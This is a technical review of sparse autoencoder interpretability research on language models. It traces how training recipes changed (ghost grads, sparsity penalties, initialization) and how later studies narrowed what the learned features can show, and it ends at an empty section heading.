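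Ghost grads kept features alive and did better than no remedy, but typically gave a worse trade-off between the two measures than resampling. Rajamanoharan traced the problem to the scaling in step 3. If the example above had 100 identical dead features instead of one, their combined output would have length 5 instead of 0.05, and the multiplier would be 0.1 instead of 10, so each feature would get a hundredth of the push. A lone dead feature therefore gets a far larger push than one of many, although there is no reason it should need one.

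Rajamanoharan's fix multiplies the ghost-grads term by the fraction of features that are dead. This version consistently outperformed the original and roughly matched resampling, especially when 20 to 100 features were active per token. Dropping step 5 made little difference.

The scaling problem may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. Treating every feature as dead gives each one a smaller push, which partly corrects the fault. When Rajamanoharan deliberately reproduced the bug, the original method kept improving as the bug's duration increased from 0 to 100,000 steps, while the corrected version hardly changed. The explanation, which the post calls a conjecture, predicts this result.

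The replication also found that a feature the method had counted as dead sometimes fired strongly. The exponential function then turned its value into an enormous number, which ruined the training run. Capping the function at 1 solved this. The slowdown was smaller than Anthropic had reported: each update took 50 percent longer, and whole training runs took about 25 percent longer or less. Even so, Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default.

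DeepMind's result and the January claim that ghost grads did at least as well as resampling could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Anthropic's version probably had the helpful bug, while DeepMind's original version followed the published description. The two teams also used different models and settings. DeepMind's test didn't prompt the withdrawal, which had come a month earlier.

### Ultralow-density features

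In one of the autoencoders from October 2023, a large group of features fired on only about one token in 10 million, while a second group fired at least a hundred times as often. Human readers could make sense of almost none of the rarer features. The team called these the ultralow-density cluster and suspected that they were an artefact of training, but couldn't say how they arose.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on another one-layer model and found that about 60 percent of them were ultralow-density, which he defined as firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. These features had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5 percent having a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, where 1 means an identical direction. Their decoder directions varied widely. When Nanda trained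 a second SAE from a different random start, the same encoder direction appeared, with a similarity of 0.96. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the language model. He also tried to prevent the encoder from using this direction, but the rare features then gathered around a new one.

In Anthropic's February 2024 update, Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan credited this replication and offered an explanation. They found that the rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are only ever weakly active. At the time, the team's SAEs subtracted a constant vector from every input before encoding it. If a neuron's activation is always close to zero, the subtraction leaves nearly the same negative number on every token.

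Suppose three weak neurons each give the SAE an input of −0.1 on every token, and a feature gives each of them a weight of 2. They add −0.6 to the feature's value on every token, just as a lower bias would. When a feature that has not learned a useful direction fires, training pushes its value down, and raising these weights is one way to do that. All such features therefore end up with similar weights. A second SAE trained on the same language model learns the same weights because the weak neurons are part of that model.

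The team concluded that the cluster was another case of the sparsity penalty killing features before they become useful. This reinterpretation leaves both earlier views partly right. The shared direction reflects the language model, as Nanda thought, but the features are a by-product of training.

A commenter on Nanda's post had already guessed much of this. The commenter suggested that the rare features were dying, but ever more slowly, because their weights change only when they fire. There could also be several directions that suppress firing, which would explain why a new cluster formed when Nanda ruled out the first direction. Nanda's report that the shared direction was not concentrated in a few neurons fits the team's account less well. His language model used a different nonlinear function from the team's, which might explain the difference.

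### The April 2024 recipe

Anthropic's April 2024 update described a new training process that used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training. A feature now counted as dead if it had not activated for 10 million samples. The threshold had been about 100 million for resampling and 2 million for ghost grads, so the percentages of dead features from the three methods aren't strictly comparable.

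The team believed that its most important change was to the sparsity penalty. The April recipe drops the old rule that every feature direction must have length 1, and puts the lengths into the loss instead:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

Here ‖d₁‖ is the length of the first feature's direction. The table shows three ways a feature can make the same contribution to the reconstruction, and the penalty for each, calculated with and without the direction's length.

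| Strength | Length of direction | Contribution | Penalty without lengths | Penalty with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2λ | 2λ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | λ | 2λ |
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 0.02λ | 2λ |

Because the sparsity penalty includes the lengths of the decoder directions, the SAE cannot lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Templeton and colleagues, who used the same method in May, described this as preventing the SAE from "cheating". After training, the team rescales every direction to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to match, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged.

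Since the team can turn any SAE trained under the new rule into one that obeys the old rule, with the same loss, the lowest possible loss must be the same under both. The new penalty can only have helped by making a good solution easier to reach. The team also stopped subtracting a constant vector before encoding. Google DeepMind pointed out that a different encoder bias has exactly the same effect as the subtraction, so omitting it can likewise affect only the course of training.

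The weight on the sparsity penalty, λ, starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first 5 percent of training steps. This fits the team's February diagnosis, because features get some time to find a useful direction before the full penalty applies. Each feature's encoder weights start equal to its decoder direction. Beta1 is 0.9, an ordinary value, rather than the zero that the team had suggested in February and DeepMind had tested and adopted. The team said it hadn't tested every decision separately, so it is unclear which changes kept the features alive.

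The team used this recipe to train SAEs with several million features "without issues". The old setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical features in large SAEs. The new recipe replaces resampling, and the comparison looks strong enough to justify the change.

The claim about dead features soon needed narrowing. When Templeton and colleagues applied the recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2 percent of the features were dead in an SAE with 1 million features, 35 percent in one with 4 million and 65 percent in one with 34 million. The largest SAE was about eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many live features. The April figure seems to hold for smaller SAEs or smaller language models, and Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features.

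### Shrinkage and the tanh penalty

Researchers call the SAE's tendency to understate live features shrinkage. A single feature whose true strength is 1 shows how large the effect is. If the SAE gives it strength *f*, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the best strength is therefore 0.95 instead of 1. The penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, whatever the true strength is, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. A feature with a true strength of 2 loses 2.5 percent, one with a strength of 0.1 loses half, and any feature below 0.05 is reduced to zero.

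In Anthropic's February 2024 update, Jermyn and colleagues blamed shrinkage for at least part of the gap between the language model's real performance and its performance with SAE reconstructions. They tried to remove it with a penalty based on the tanh function, which rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1:

penalty = (A/B) tanh(Bf)

For a feature that is barely active, this penalty has the same slope as the ordinary one. For a strongly active feature it is almost flat, so understating the feature's strength barely reduces the penalty. With A = 0.1 and B = 4, the best strength in the example above is about 0.9999.

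The tanh penalty did better on the usual measures, often by a wide margin. SAEs trained with it recovered more of the language model's performance for a given number of active features. But their features were much harder to interpret, and far more of them fired on a large share of all tokens, in some cases over 10 percent. The team varied both constants in the penalty and tried several small changes to the architecture but couldn't fix the problem.

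The team also could not explain the very frequent features. One theory was that the ordinary penalty helps by continuing to push down strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory implied that a strong enough tanh penalty should also get rid of these features, but it didn't. The team stopped pursuing the tanh penalty because it no longer seemed promising. It still thought a different penalty might solve shrinkage, and it was also excited by an outside proposal to retrain some of the SAE's weights without any penalty at the end.

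The problem had gone by Anthropic's August 2024 update, six months later. SAEs with a tanh penalty now had about as many frequent features as other recent designs, and these were about as easy to interpret. The team's best guess was that the April changes had fixed the problem, but it had not tested this by removing them one at a time.

Anthropic's January 2025 update then made tanh part of its standard recipe. The penalty is now λ times the sum of tanh(4f‖d‖) over all features, where ‖d‖ is the direction's length, which the April penalty also includes. Each clearly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty, however strong it is, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features, as researchers originally wanted.

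The recipe also replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which was developed outside Anthropic. A JumpReLU returns a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature. For example, if interference produces false values of up to 1 and a feature's true value is 3, an ordinary ReLU can remove the false values only with a bias of −1, which also lowers the true value to 2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the false values and keeps the true value at 3.

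Other differences from the first attempt include a sparsity weight that now rises throughout training, rather than only over the first 5 percent as in the April recipe, and a small extra penalty on features that don't fire. The team found this penalty "extremely helpful" against dead features but gave no percentage. These later additions aren't needed to explain why tanh began to work, because the frequent, uninterpretable features had already disappeared by August. The April changes remain the most likely cause, but that is a guess without a direct test.

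The return of the tanh penalty is an unusual reversal because the team resumed using a method it had abandoned. The February observations may still be correct for the training process used at the time, but the inference that the penalty itself was not worth pursuing turned out to be wrong.

Outside researchers had found other ways to avoid shrinkage, and the team tested two of them in June 2024. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A gated SAE uses one calculation to determine which features are active and another to determine how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the first. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis of Circuits Updates June 2024*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI.com, both designs rebuilt the activations more accurately than ordinary SAEs at a similar number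 of active features. Their features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, both to human raters who didn't know which design each feature came from and in an automated test.

Anthropic's August comparison of six sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs found that all the newer designs beat the ordinary SAE. The differences among the newer ones were too small for the team's tests to separate, and the team suggested choosing between them on other grounds, such as ease of use. The newer designs superseded the ordinary SAE, but the features it had already found were no worse than before.

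### Starting points for training

The starting values of an SAE's parameters can affect the result of training, and the team chose them more carefully in later recipes. The team said the initial lengths of the feature directions in the April 2024 recipe were "set in an unprincipled way". The January 2025 recipe included a formula for the initial weights, which the team corrected after publication. It also used a sample of data to set each feature's bias so that about 10,000 features fire on each input at the start of training. Far fewer features are active in a finished SAE, but a feature that fires often early on has many chances to learn. The team considered this step important for avoiding dead features.

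Anthropic's October 2025 update described a method called Data Point Initialization. For each feature, it picks a random activation vector, subtracts the average of all the chosen vectors, and mixes in random noise. For SAEs, the mixture was 80 percent data and 20 percent noise. The result is the feature's starting direction in both the encoder and the decoder. Real activations occupy only some parts of the space, so features that start there need to change less during training.

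For the largest SAE tested, with 524,000 features, the method reduced the number of active features by about 17 percent and the squared error by about 4 percent. For a related kind of network that reads several layers at once, it reduced active features by only about 1 percent and squared error by about 2.3 percent. The team acknowledged a few days later that an earlier article by Peigné, an outside researcher, had proposed the same basic idea.

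Data Point Initialization also resembles the resampling method of 2023, which restarted dead features from real activation vectors. Resampling used vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly, and only for features that had already died, whereas Data Point Initialization picks vectors at random and uses them to initialize every feature. The team had abandoned resampling as a way to repair dead features, but a similar idea proved useful at the start of training. The new method replaces the older starting values, though there is no sign that SAEs trained from them were faulty.

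### Lower loss and better features

Anthropic's April 2024 update said the work on its training recipe was "explicitly focused on lowering loss" and did not address the fact that loss is only a proxy for the real goal. The team was generally willing to adopt a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 percent, or if it made training simpler at about the same loss.

Two SAEs can have nearly the same loss but very different numbers of active features. In some cases, when the team trained an SAE with half as many features for twice as long, the squared error and the sum of the strengths changed by less than 1 percent, but the number of active features fell by 30 percent, which is a big change for someone who wants to read the features. The loss also can't help to choose λ, because losses with different values of λ aren't comparable. In a one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10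 cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20 and the recovered performance from 98.3 to 91.4 percent. The team chose λ by looking at which value gave the most useful features.

The first tanh experiments are the clearest case of measurements improving while the features got worse. The tanh penalty improved the results on active features and recovered performance, but these measures, like the training loss, are only proxies for how readable the features are. If the team had looked only at these two measures, it would have adopted the penalty in February 2024 and got less readable features.

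Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead features, provided the sparsity coefficient λ was reasonable. They had "little confidence" that the loss was the best measure. Another note in Anthropic's April update warned that the link between loss and useful features might not hold at sufficient scale.

Anthropic's August 2024 update tried to measure interpretability directly, with two tests in which a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, did the judging:

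- In the contrastive test, the researchers start with two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a certain concept, such as sarcasm. They take a feature that fires on just one of the sentences, show Claude examples of text that activates it, and ask which sentence made it fire.
- In the sorting test, Claude sees examples of text that activate each of two features, and then has to decide which feature a new piece of text activates.

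Guessing would be right half the time in both. A high score means that a feature's examples give a good idea of when it will fire.

The team chose these three tests from a large number of candidates because their scores improved reliably as the loss fell. Earlier experiments had strongly suggested that lower loss meant better features, so the team reasoned that a good test should reflect this. That is a reasonable way to discard noisy tests, but it means the three can't count as independent evidence that lower loss means better features. With many candidates, a few may also agree with the loss by chance.

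The comparison of SAE designs is somewhat more informative, since the team had not used the new designs to choose the scores. The newer designs scored better for interpretability than the ordinary SAE, though they could have scored worse even while rebuilding activations more accurately, as the first tanh SAEs might well have done. This supports the move away from the ordinary SAE, but it provides little evidence about small gains in the loss, because the scores couldn't separate the newer designs from one another. The October 2025 work on starting points again reported only the number of active features and the squared error, so its 17 percent gain in sparsity is well measured, but we don't know whether it made the features more or less readable.

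## Revisions to what sparse autoencoder features are said to show

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features from whatever activations a researcher gives it. Those features may be the units the language model computes with, or they may only be a useful way for people to describe its activations. Anthropic's team left this question open in 2023, and most of its later notes on the subject limit what researchers can conclude from finding an interpretable feature.

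### The definition of a feature

The team had these doubts before it published its first article on SAEs. In Anthropic's May 2023 update, the researchers reported that sparse decompositions of real activations sometimes suggested simple hypotheses, but nothing had persuaded them that these were the "fundamental truth" of a model rather than just "a convenient lens" that reveals some features and obscures others.

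Because they had no satisfying definition of a feature, six Anthropic researchers proposed a testable one, in which features are the simplest factorization of the activations. A larger dictionary of features takes more information to describe, but it usually allows sparser feature strengths, which take less. The right dictionary would give the best trade-off between total information and reconstruction error. The definition worked on artificial data made by squeezing sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. The best trade-off came when the dictionary had exactly the true number of features, and the plotted curves visibly "bounced" at that point. The researchers wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

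Anthropic's January 2024 update describes the team's search for a related sign in small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Dictionary learning often found readable features, each tied to one digit, with several per digit for the different ways of drawing it. The researchers had hoped for an "elbow" in the error curve, a point after which extra features hardly help, because it would suggest that the dictionary was complete. They found no elbow, and to get a low error they needed either about as many features as images or many active features per image.

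The features might therefore have been just clusters of similar images. The team's best evidence against this was that a feature for "0" also raised the network's score for "0", but this isn't very strong evidence. The network has to separate the digits anyway, so the average activation of any cluster of zeros would probably raise that score too.

The researchers also found interpretable features in language models, but no clear evidence that these were the true features or all of them. They thought this was less surprising given feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones, so there may be no size at which a dictionary is complete. They left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

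### The five hurdles and dark matter

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, two months after *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Chris Olah reviewed the state of the field in a note called "The Next Five Hurdles". A year earlier, he would have ranked superposition as the field's most important problem, moving from understanding many pieces to understanding a whole model second, and attention superposition a distant third.

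Olah now thought there had been enough progress on superposition to consider the problems beyond it. He saw five hurdles, which were features missing from the dictionary, superposition across layers, attention superposition, interference weights, and moving from understanding the parts to understanding the whole. He was fairly optimistic because researchers could work on these in parallel, whereas superposition had often blocked all later work.

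In a second note in the same update, Olah discussed the features the team had not found. The team had found 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighborhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places and each place has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, or more than a billion. Olah called these rare features the "dark matter" of neural networks. They could be the vast majority of features, though each matters little because it is so rarely active. Without much more efficient methods, features below a certain frequency may be impossible to find.

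The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop by combining features for cafés, the neighborhood and the words in its name, which would require far fewer features. Olah presented the idea as a possibility and didn't claim to have measured anything.

A later experiment by outside researchers suggests that SAEs miss rare features even when they have enough capacity to represent them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features, almost all from the most frequent. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered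 43 percent. Yet all four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered decent. Twenty active features is a lot for 100 dimensions, so the percentages may not carry over to a language model with thousands of dimensions.

Dark matter, the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to extract, limits what anyone can conclude from the dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. An SAE feature for a topic is some evidence that the model represents the topic, but the lack of one is very little evidence that it doesn't. This is a problem for safety work, where researchers would like to show that a model is not representing something dangerous.

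### Linear and multidimensional features

In a third note in the July update, Olah revised a definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. Outside work by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features had made him realize that this mixed up two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he kept only this one. It has two conditions:

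- Composition as addition: the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a feature that is present more strongly has a longer vector in the same direction.

A feature that meets both conditions can still take up more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as an angle on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each day about 51 degrees after the last. Tuesday is then (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), and the midnight between them is (0.22, 0.97). A Tuesday twice as strong is (1.25, 1.56), which has the same angle but twice the length. Olah's test for a multidimensional feature is similar. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that suggests one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones.

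Each SAE feature is a single direction, so an SAE can't represent such a circle as one unit and has to cut it into slices. A dictionary might have 7 slices for the days of the week or 168 for the hours, and neither number is more correct. This could be one reason the team never found an elbow.

Sometimes the model itself divides a continuous variable into ranges. In the vision network Inception v1, about ten neurons each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations. Olah and Joshua Batson studied this "emergent discretization" in a toy model in the May 2023 update. They suggested that it might be what people mean by a feature, but warned that the finest divisions might only result from a failure of optimization.

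Most of the older evidence for linear representations still holds under the new definition. A researcher who looks for the concept of Tuesday in a model, or adds it to change the model's behavior, still works with one direction. But the new definition weakens the assumption behind the dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that each learned direction is a separate unit, since some directions could be arbitrary slices of a larger feature.

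Olah considered mathematical linearity much more important than one-dimensionality, and wrote that without it researchers would be "back to the drawing board". Linearity can fail in principle. In the January 2024 update, Brian Chen and Olah described a one-layer model that they forced to use very few neurons at a time. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy". After a weak activation the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and after a strong one it predicted "acy". The meaning of the activation changed with its strength, which breaks the second condition. But Chen and Olah had trained the model in an unusual way that severely limited its performance, so ordinary models may well not do this.

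### Feature sensitivity

The July note on sensitivity, by Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Batson, most directly narrows the claims of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For a feature with a label such as "brain sciences", it distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present.

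Suppose 100 out of 1,000 passages are about brain science, and a feature meant to represent brain science fires on 20 passages, 18 of them about brain science. Its specificity is 90 percent (18 of 20), but its sensitivity is only 18 percent (18 of 100). Someone who reads only the passages where the feature fires would think it nearly perfect. Anthropic's team had mostly evaluated its features this way, because specificity is much easier to check.

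To measure sensitivity, the researchers needed passages that contained a concept whether or not the feature fired. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets, each 128 tokens long, and rate their relevance to each of the four concepts the article had highlighted on a scale from 0 to 10. They kept snippets rated at least 9 and counted a feature as successful if it fired anywhere in the snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the data to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions mostly did not fire. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about the growth of axons in the central nervous system, and the tourist feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

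Other features in the dictionary were more sensitive but often harder to interpret. The feature that fired most often on the brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects. The best result was for the tourist concept, where a feature for the history of tourist attractions fired in every snippet rated 9 or higher.

Several features may together represent one topic. The researchers found one that fired near the word "brain", often where the original feature did not fire. The labels may also have been too broad, in which case the features respond correctly to something narrower than "brain sciences". But even considering several features together, the researchers couldn't account for all clear instances of a concept. They said that in the worst case this was a sign of dark matter or another fundamental problem. The article's finding that the concept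 is usually present when the feature fires still stands, but it doesn't follow that the feature represents the whole concept.

The same problem partly motivated the interpretability tests in Anthropic's August 2024 update. The team often found that a feature fired on one prompt but not on another that its label seemed to fit equally well. A "flower" feature, for instance, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. The contrastive test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences to measure how often a feature's examples fail to predict such differences. The sorting test addresses another problem, which is that dictionaries contain clusters of features that look alike but fire in different contexts. The researchers cautioned that both tests capture only one notion of interpretability.

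The August update also described a way to explain features without relying on a reader's label. Emmanuel Ameisen and Batson inserted a feature's direction into a model in place of the "X" in "The meaning of the word X is", and let the model finish the sentence. A feature for "big" in an 18-layer model produced "big". An early feature for Michael Jordan produced "he is the greatest of all time" but never his name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature that fired on "sheet" in the context of spreadsheets produced a definition of a thin, flat piece of material. So these directions carry meaning in the model, but not always the meaning the examples suggest. The method worked less often for complex concepts and large models.

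### Effects on the model's output

A feature may match a concept well and still play no part in the model's computation. Jack Lindsey tested for this in Anthropic's April 2024 update, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, Lindsey took inputs on which it was active, either removed it or doubled its strength, and measured how much the model's loss rose. Lindsey then compared this with the effect of same-sized changes in other directions. Lindsey concluded that models are significantly more sensitive to features than chance would predict, though the results were preliminary.

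The results depend heavily on the controls used. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a random direction may hardly matter to the model. SAE features would then look special just because they lie in directions where activations vary more. Lindsey recognized this and added a stronger control.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) developed a better baseline for GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*). They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same overall spread as real ones and used the difference within each pair as a direction. In a forum post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee reports that SAE features always affected the output more than purely random directions did. Against the new baseline, the result depended on the type of SAE and how sparse it was, and sparser SAEs had more influential features. Lindsey had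 found that removing a feature does much more damage than doubling it. Lee suggests this may be because any change that subtracts part of the original activation seems to have a large effect.

*Finding Features in Transformers*, a LessWrong post that compares SAE features with contrastive directions, reports a less favorable result. A contrastive direction is the average difference between a model's activations on two kinds of text, here English and Mandarin. Shifting activations along this direction produced a response in later layers at much smaller shifts than SAE directions required, and the SAE directions behaved much like random ones. Together, the follow-ups support a weaker version of the April claim. Removing or amplifying SAE features does change a model's output, but there is no consistent evidence that their directions are more important than others along which activations normally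 vary.

Even when some features clearly affect the output, it is hard to tell which ones will. In Anthropic's May 2026 update, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Turner studied features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLP layers. They asked a model for the color of grass. Two of the active features fired on text about green and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

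The features differed in which later features they were connected to. The ineffective feature was connected to features for the numerical color codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. The table gives the correct feature's average position, where 0 is first, 1 is last and guessing would give 0.5.

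| Information about each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did barely better than guessing when given only the activating text, which researchers usually use to label features. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen groups in which the features looked alike, and ten groups is a small sample. Still, a label based on activating text describes when a feature fires and can be a poor guide to what the feature does.

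### Dense features

Most of the revisions so far make claims about features less certain, but one makes dense features look more real. These features fire on a large share of all tokens, and SAEs and similar networks usually learn a few of them. The team had often assumed that they were noise. Frequent features also made its first tanh SAEs look like a failure in February 2024.

In Anthropic's April 2025 update, Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned grammar or how text divides into tokens, such as commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. Chen and Batson were somewhat surprised that such dense features existed, since a dictionary that large might have split them into rarer ones. Because the features had not been split, the researchers suspected that all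 ten had some interpretable role.

Outside work supports this reinterpretation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes dense SAE features that track a token's position or part of speech, and others that relate to the output. Position and other structural signals are more common in early layers, and output signals in late ones. The paper concludes that some of a model's functions are inherently dense.

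In an edit a few weeks after publication, Chen and Batson noted that dense SAE features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, but their transcoder features did not. They saw no contradiction, because an SAE represents activations while a transcoder represents the computation between them. The result also shows a limit of the sparsity assumption built into the loss. If a model has some features that are active most of the time, the sparsity penalty works against finding them cleanly.

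### Features as classifiers

If SAE features are the concepts a model uses, they should be good for detecting those concepts. The standard alternative is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and learns the weights from labeled examples. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared the two on prompts related to biological weapons. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text.

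Classifiers using features did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, on machine-written prompts, provided the researchers took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. In Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Features had their largest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, where the feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier scored 0.90 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Bricken and colleagues nevertheless called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

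The team also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifier that used the features, even though the residual should be useless if the features captured everything relevant. The team guessed that shrinkage leaves small remnants of each feature in the residual, but didn't investigate, so the dictionary may also have been missing relevant information.

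Features did have the clear benefit that people can interpret them. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics. In the machine-written training data, such instructions happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts. Interpreting the feature helped the researchers find this flaw in their data, which would have been hard to see in the raw activations.

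Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more demanding test in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included harmful requests disguised in ways that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to do better on the new data because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

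Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations generalized better than the SAE features, scoring 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature fit even the training data. About 20 features together did, but they performed distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the linear probe. Probes on the SAE's reconstructions lost about 0.002 on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data, so the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

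This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result on translated prompts. A biological topic may be closer to a single concept than harmful intent is, and Anthropic's classifiers could draw on many features from SAEs trained on extra text about the topic. Smith and colleagues also doubted, in hindsight, that even a perfect SAE should be expected to do best on their test. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a feature that tracks an accidental pattern can be just as clean as one that tracks harmful intent.

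Other groups had similar trouble. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods without SAEs could also find flaws in datasets, the one use for which both Anthropic and DeepMind had praised SAEs. The same researchers recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

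DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs as a result. It judged that they were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. The team kept SAEs for exploring puzzling behavior, where they have an advantage over probes because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

### Dependence on seeds, data and sparsity

If features are a model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) summarize the outside research on whether they do in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs initialized with different random seeds learn substantially different features, but Lan and colleagues found that these features span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reconciled the two results by showing that the features that change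 with the seed contribute little and cluster in small subspaces that do recur.

Two SAEs can identify the same plane but describe it with different pairs of axes. In such cases, the plane is a better candidate for the model's own unit than either pair of axes. *Towards Monosemanticity* suggested that features exist in some sense beyond a single model, but this may be true of groups of features more often than of individual ones.

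The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and matched the features of each smaller run one-to-one with those of the largest. In one setup, only 2 percent matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. The smallest runs still came close to the largest in reconstruction, and their features often scored higher for interpretability. The researchers also prove that the features would converge with unlimited data, but the proof assumes a single best dictionary, and whether one exists is disputed.

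Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct level of sparsity for an SAE, although researchers often treat this choice, too, as a matter of taste. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that also used 11 learned the features exactly. When an SAE could use only 5, it merged features that tend to occur together, because a merged feature can stand in for several at once.

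The SAE with mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true features and the same limit of 5 active features had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves an SAE away from the true features, and comparing the two SAEs by error and sparsity would favor the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of the same mixing in Gemma 2 2B and conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

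Their result suggests that better settings would produce better features, but their main toy model has more dimensions than features, so it doesn't need superposition. Korznikov and colleagues used far more features than dimensions and set the sparsity correctly. Even when all features were equally common, three of their four SAE designs recovered almost nothing, with one of the three finding only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 99.9 percent. The right sparsity is probably necessary, but the design of the SAE also matters.

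Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether the usual scores would reveal a bad dictionary. On two real language models, they trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behavior.

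This result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the scores, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAE features are random. In one version, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet that condition and still have a learned component of length 0.6. The experiment does show that a good score doesn't by itself establish that a dictionary is correct.

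### Turn-averaged autoencoders

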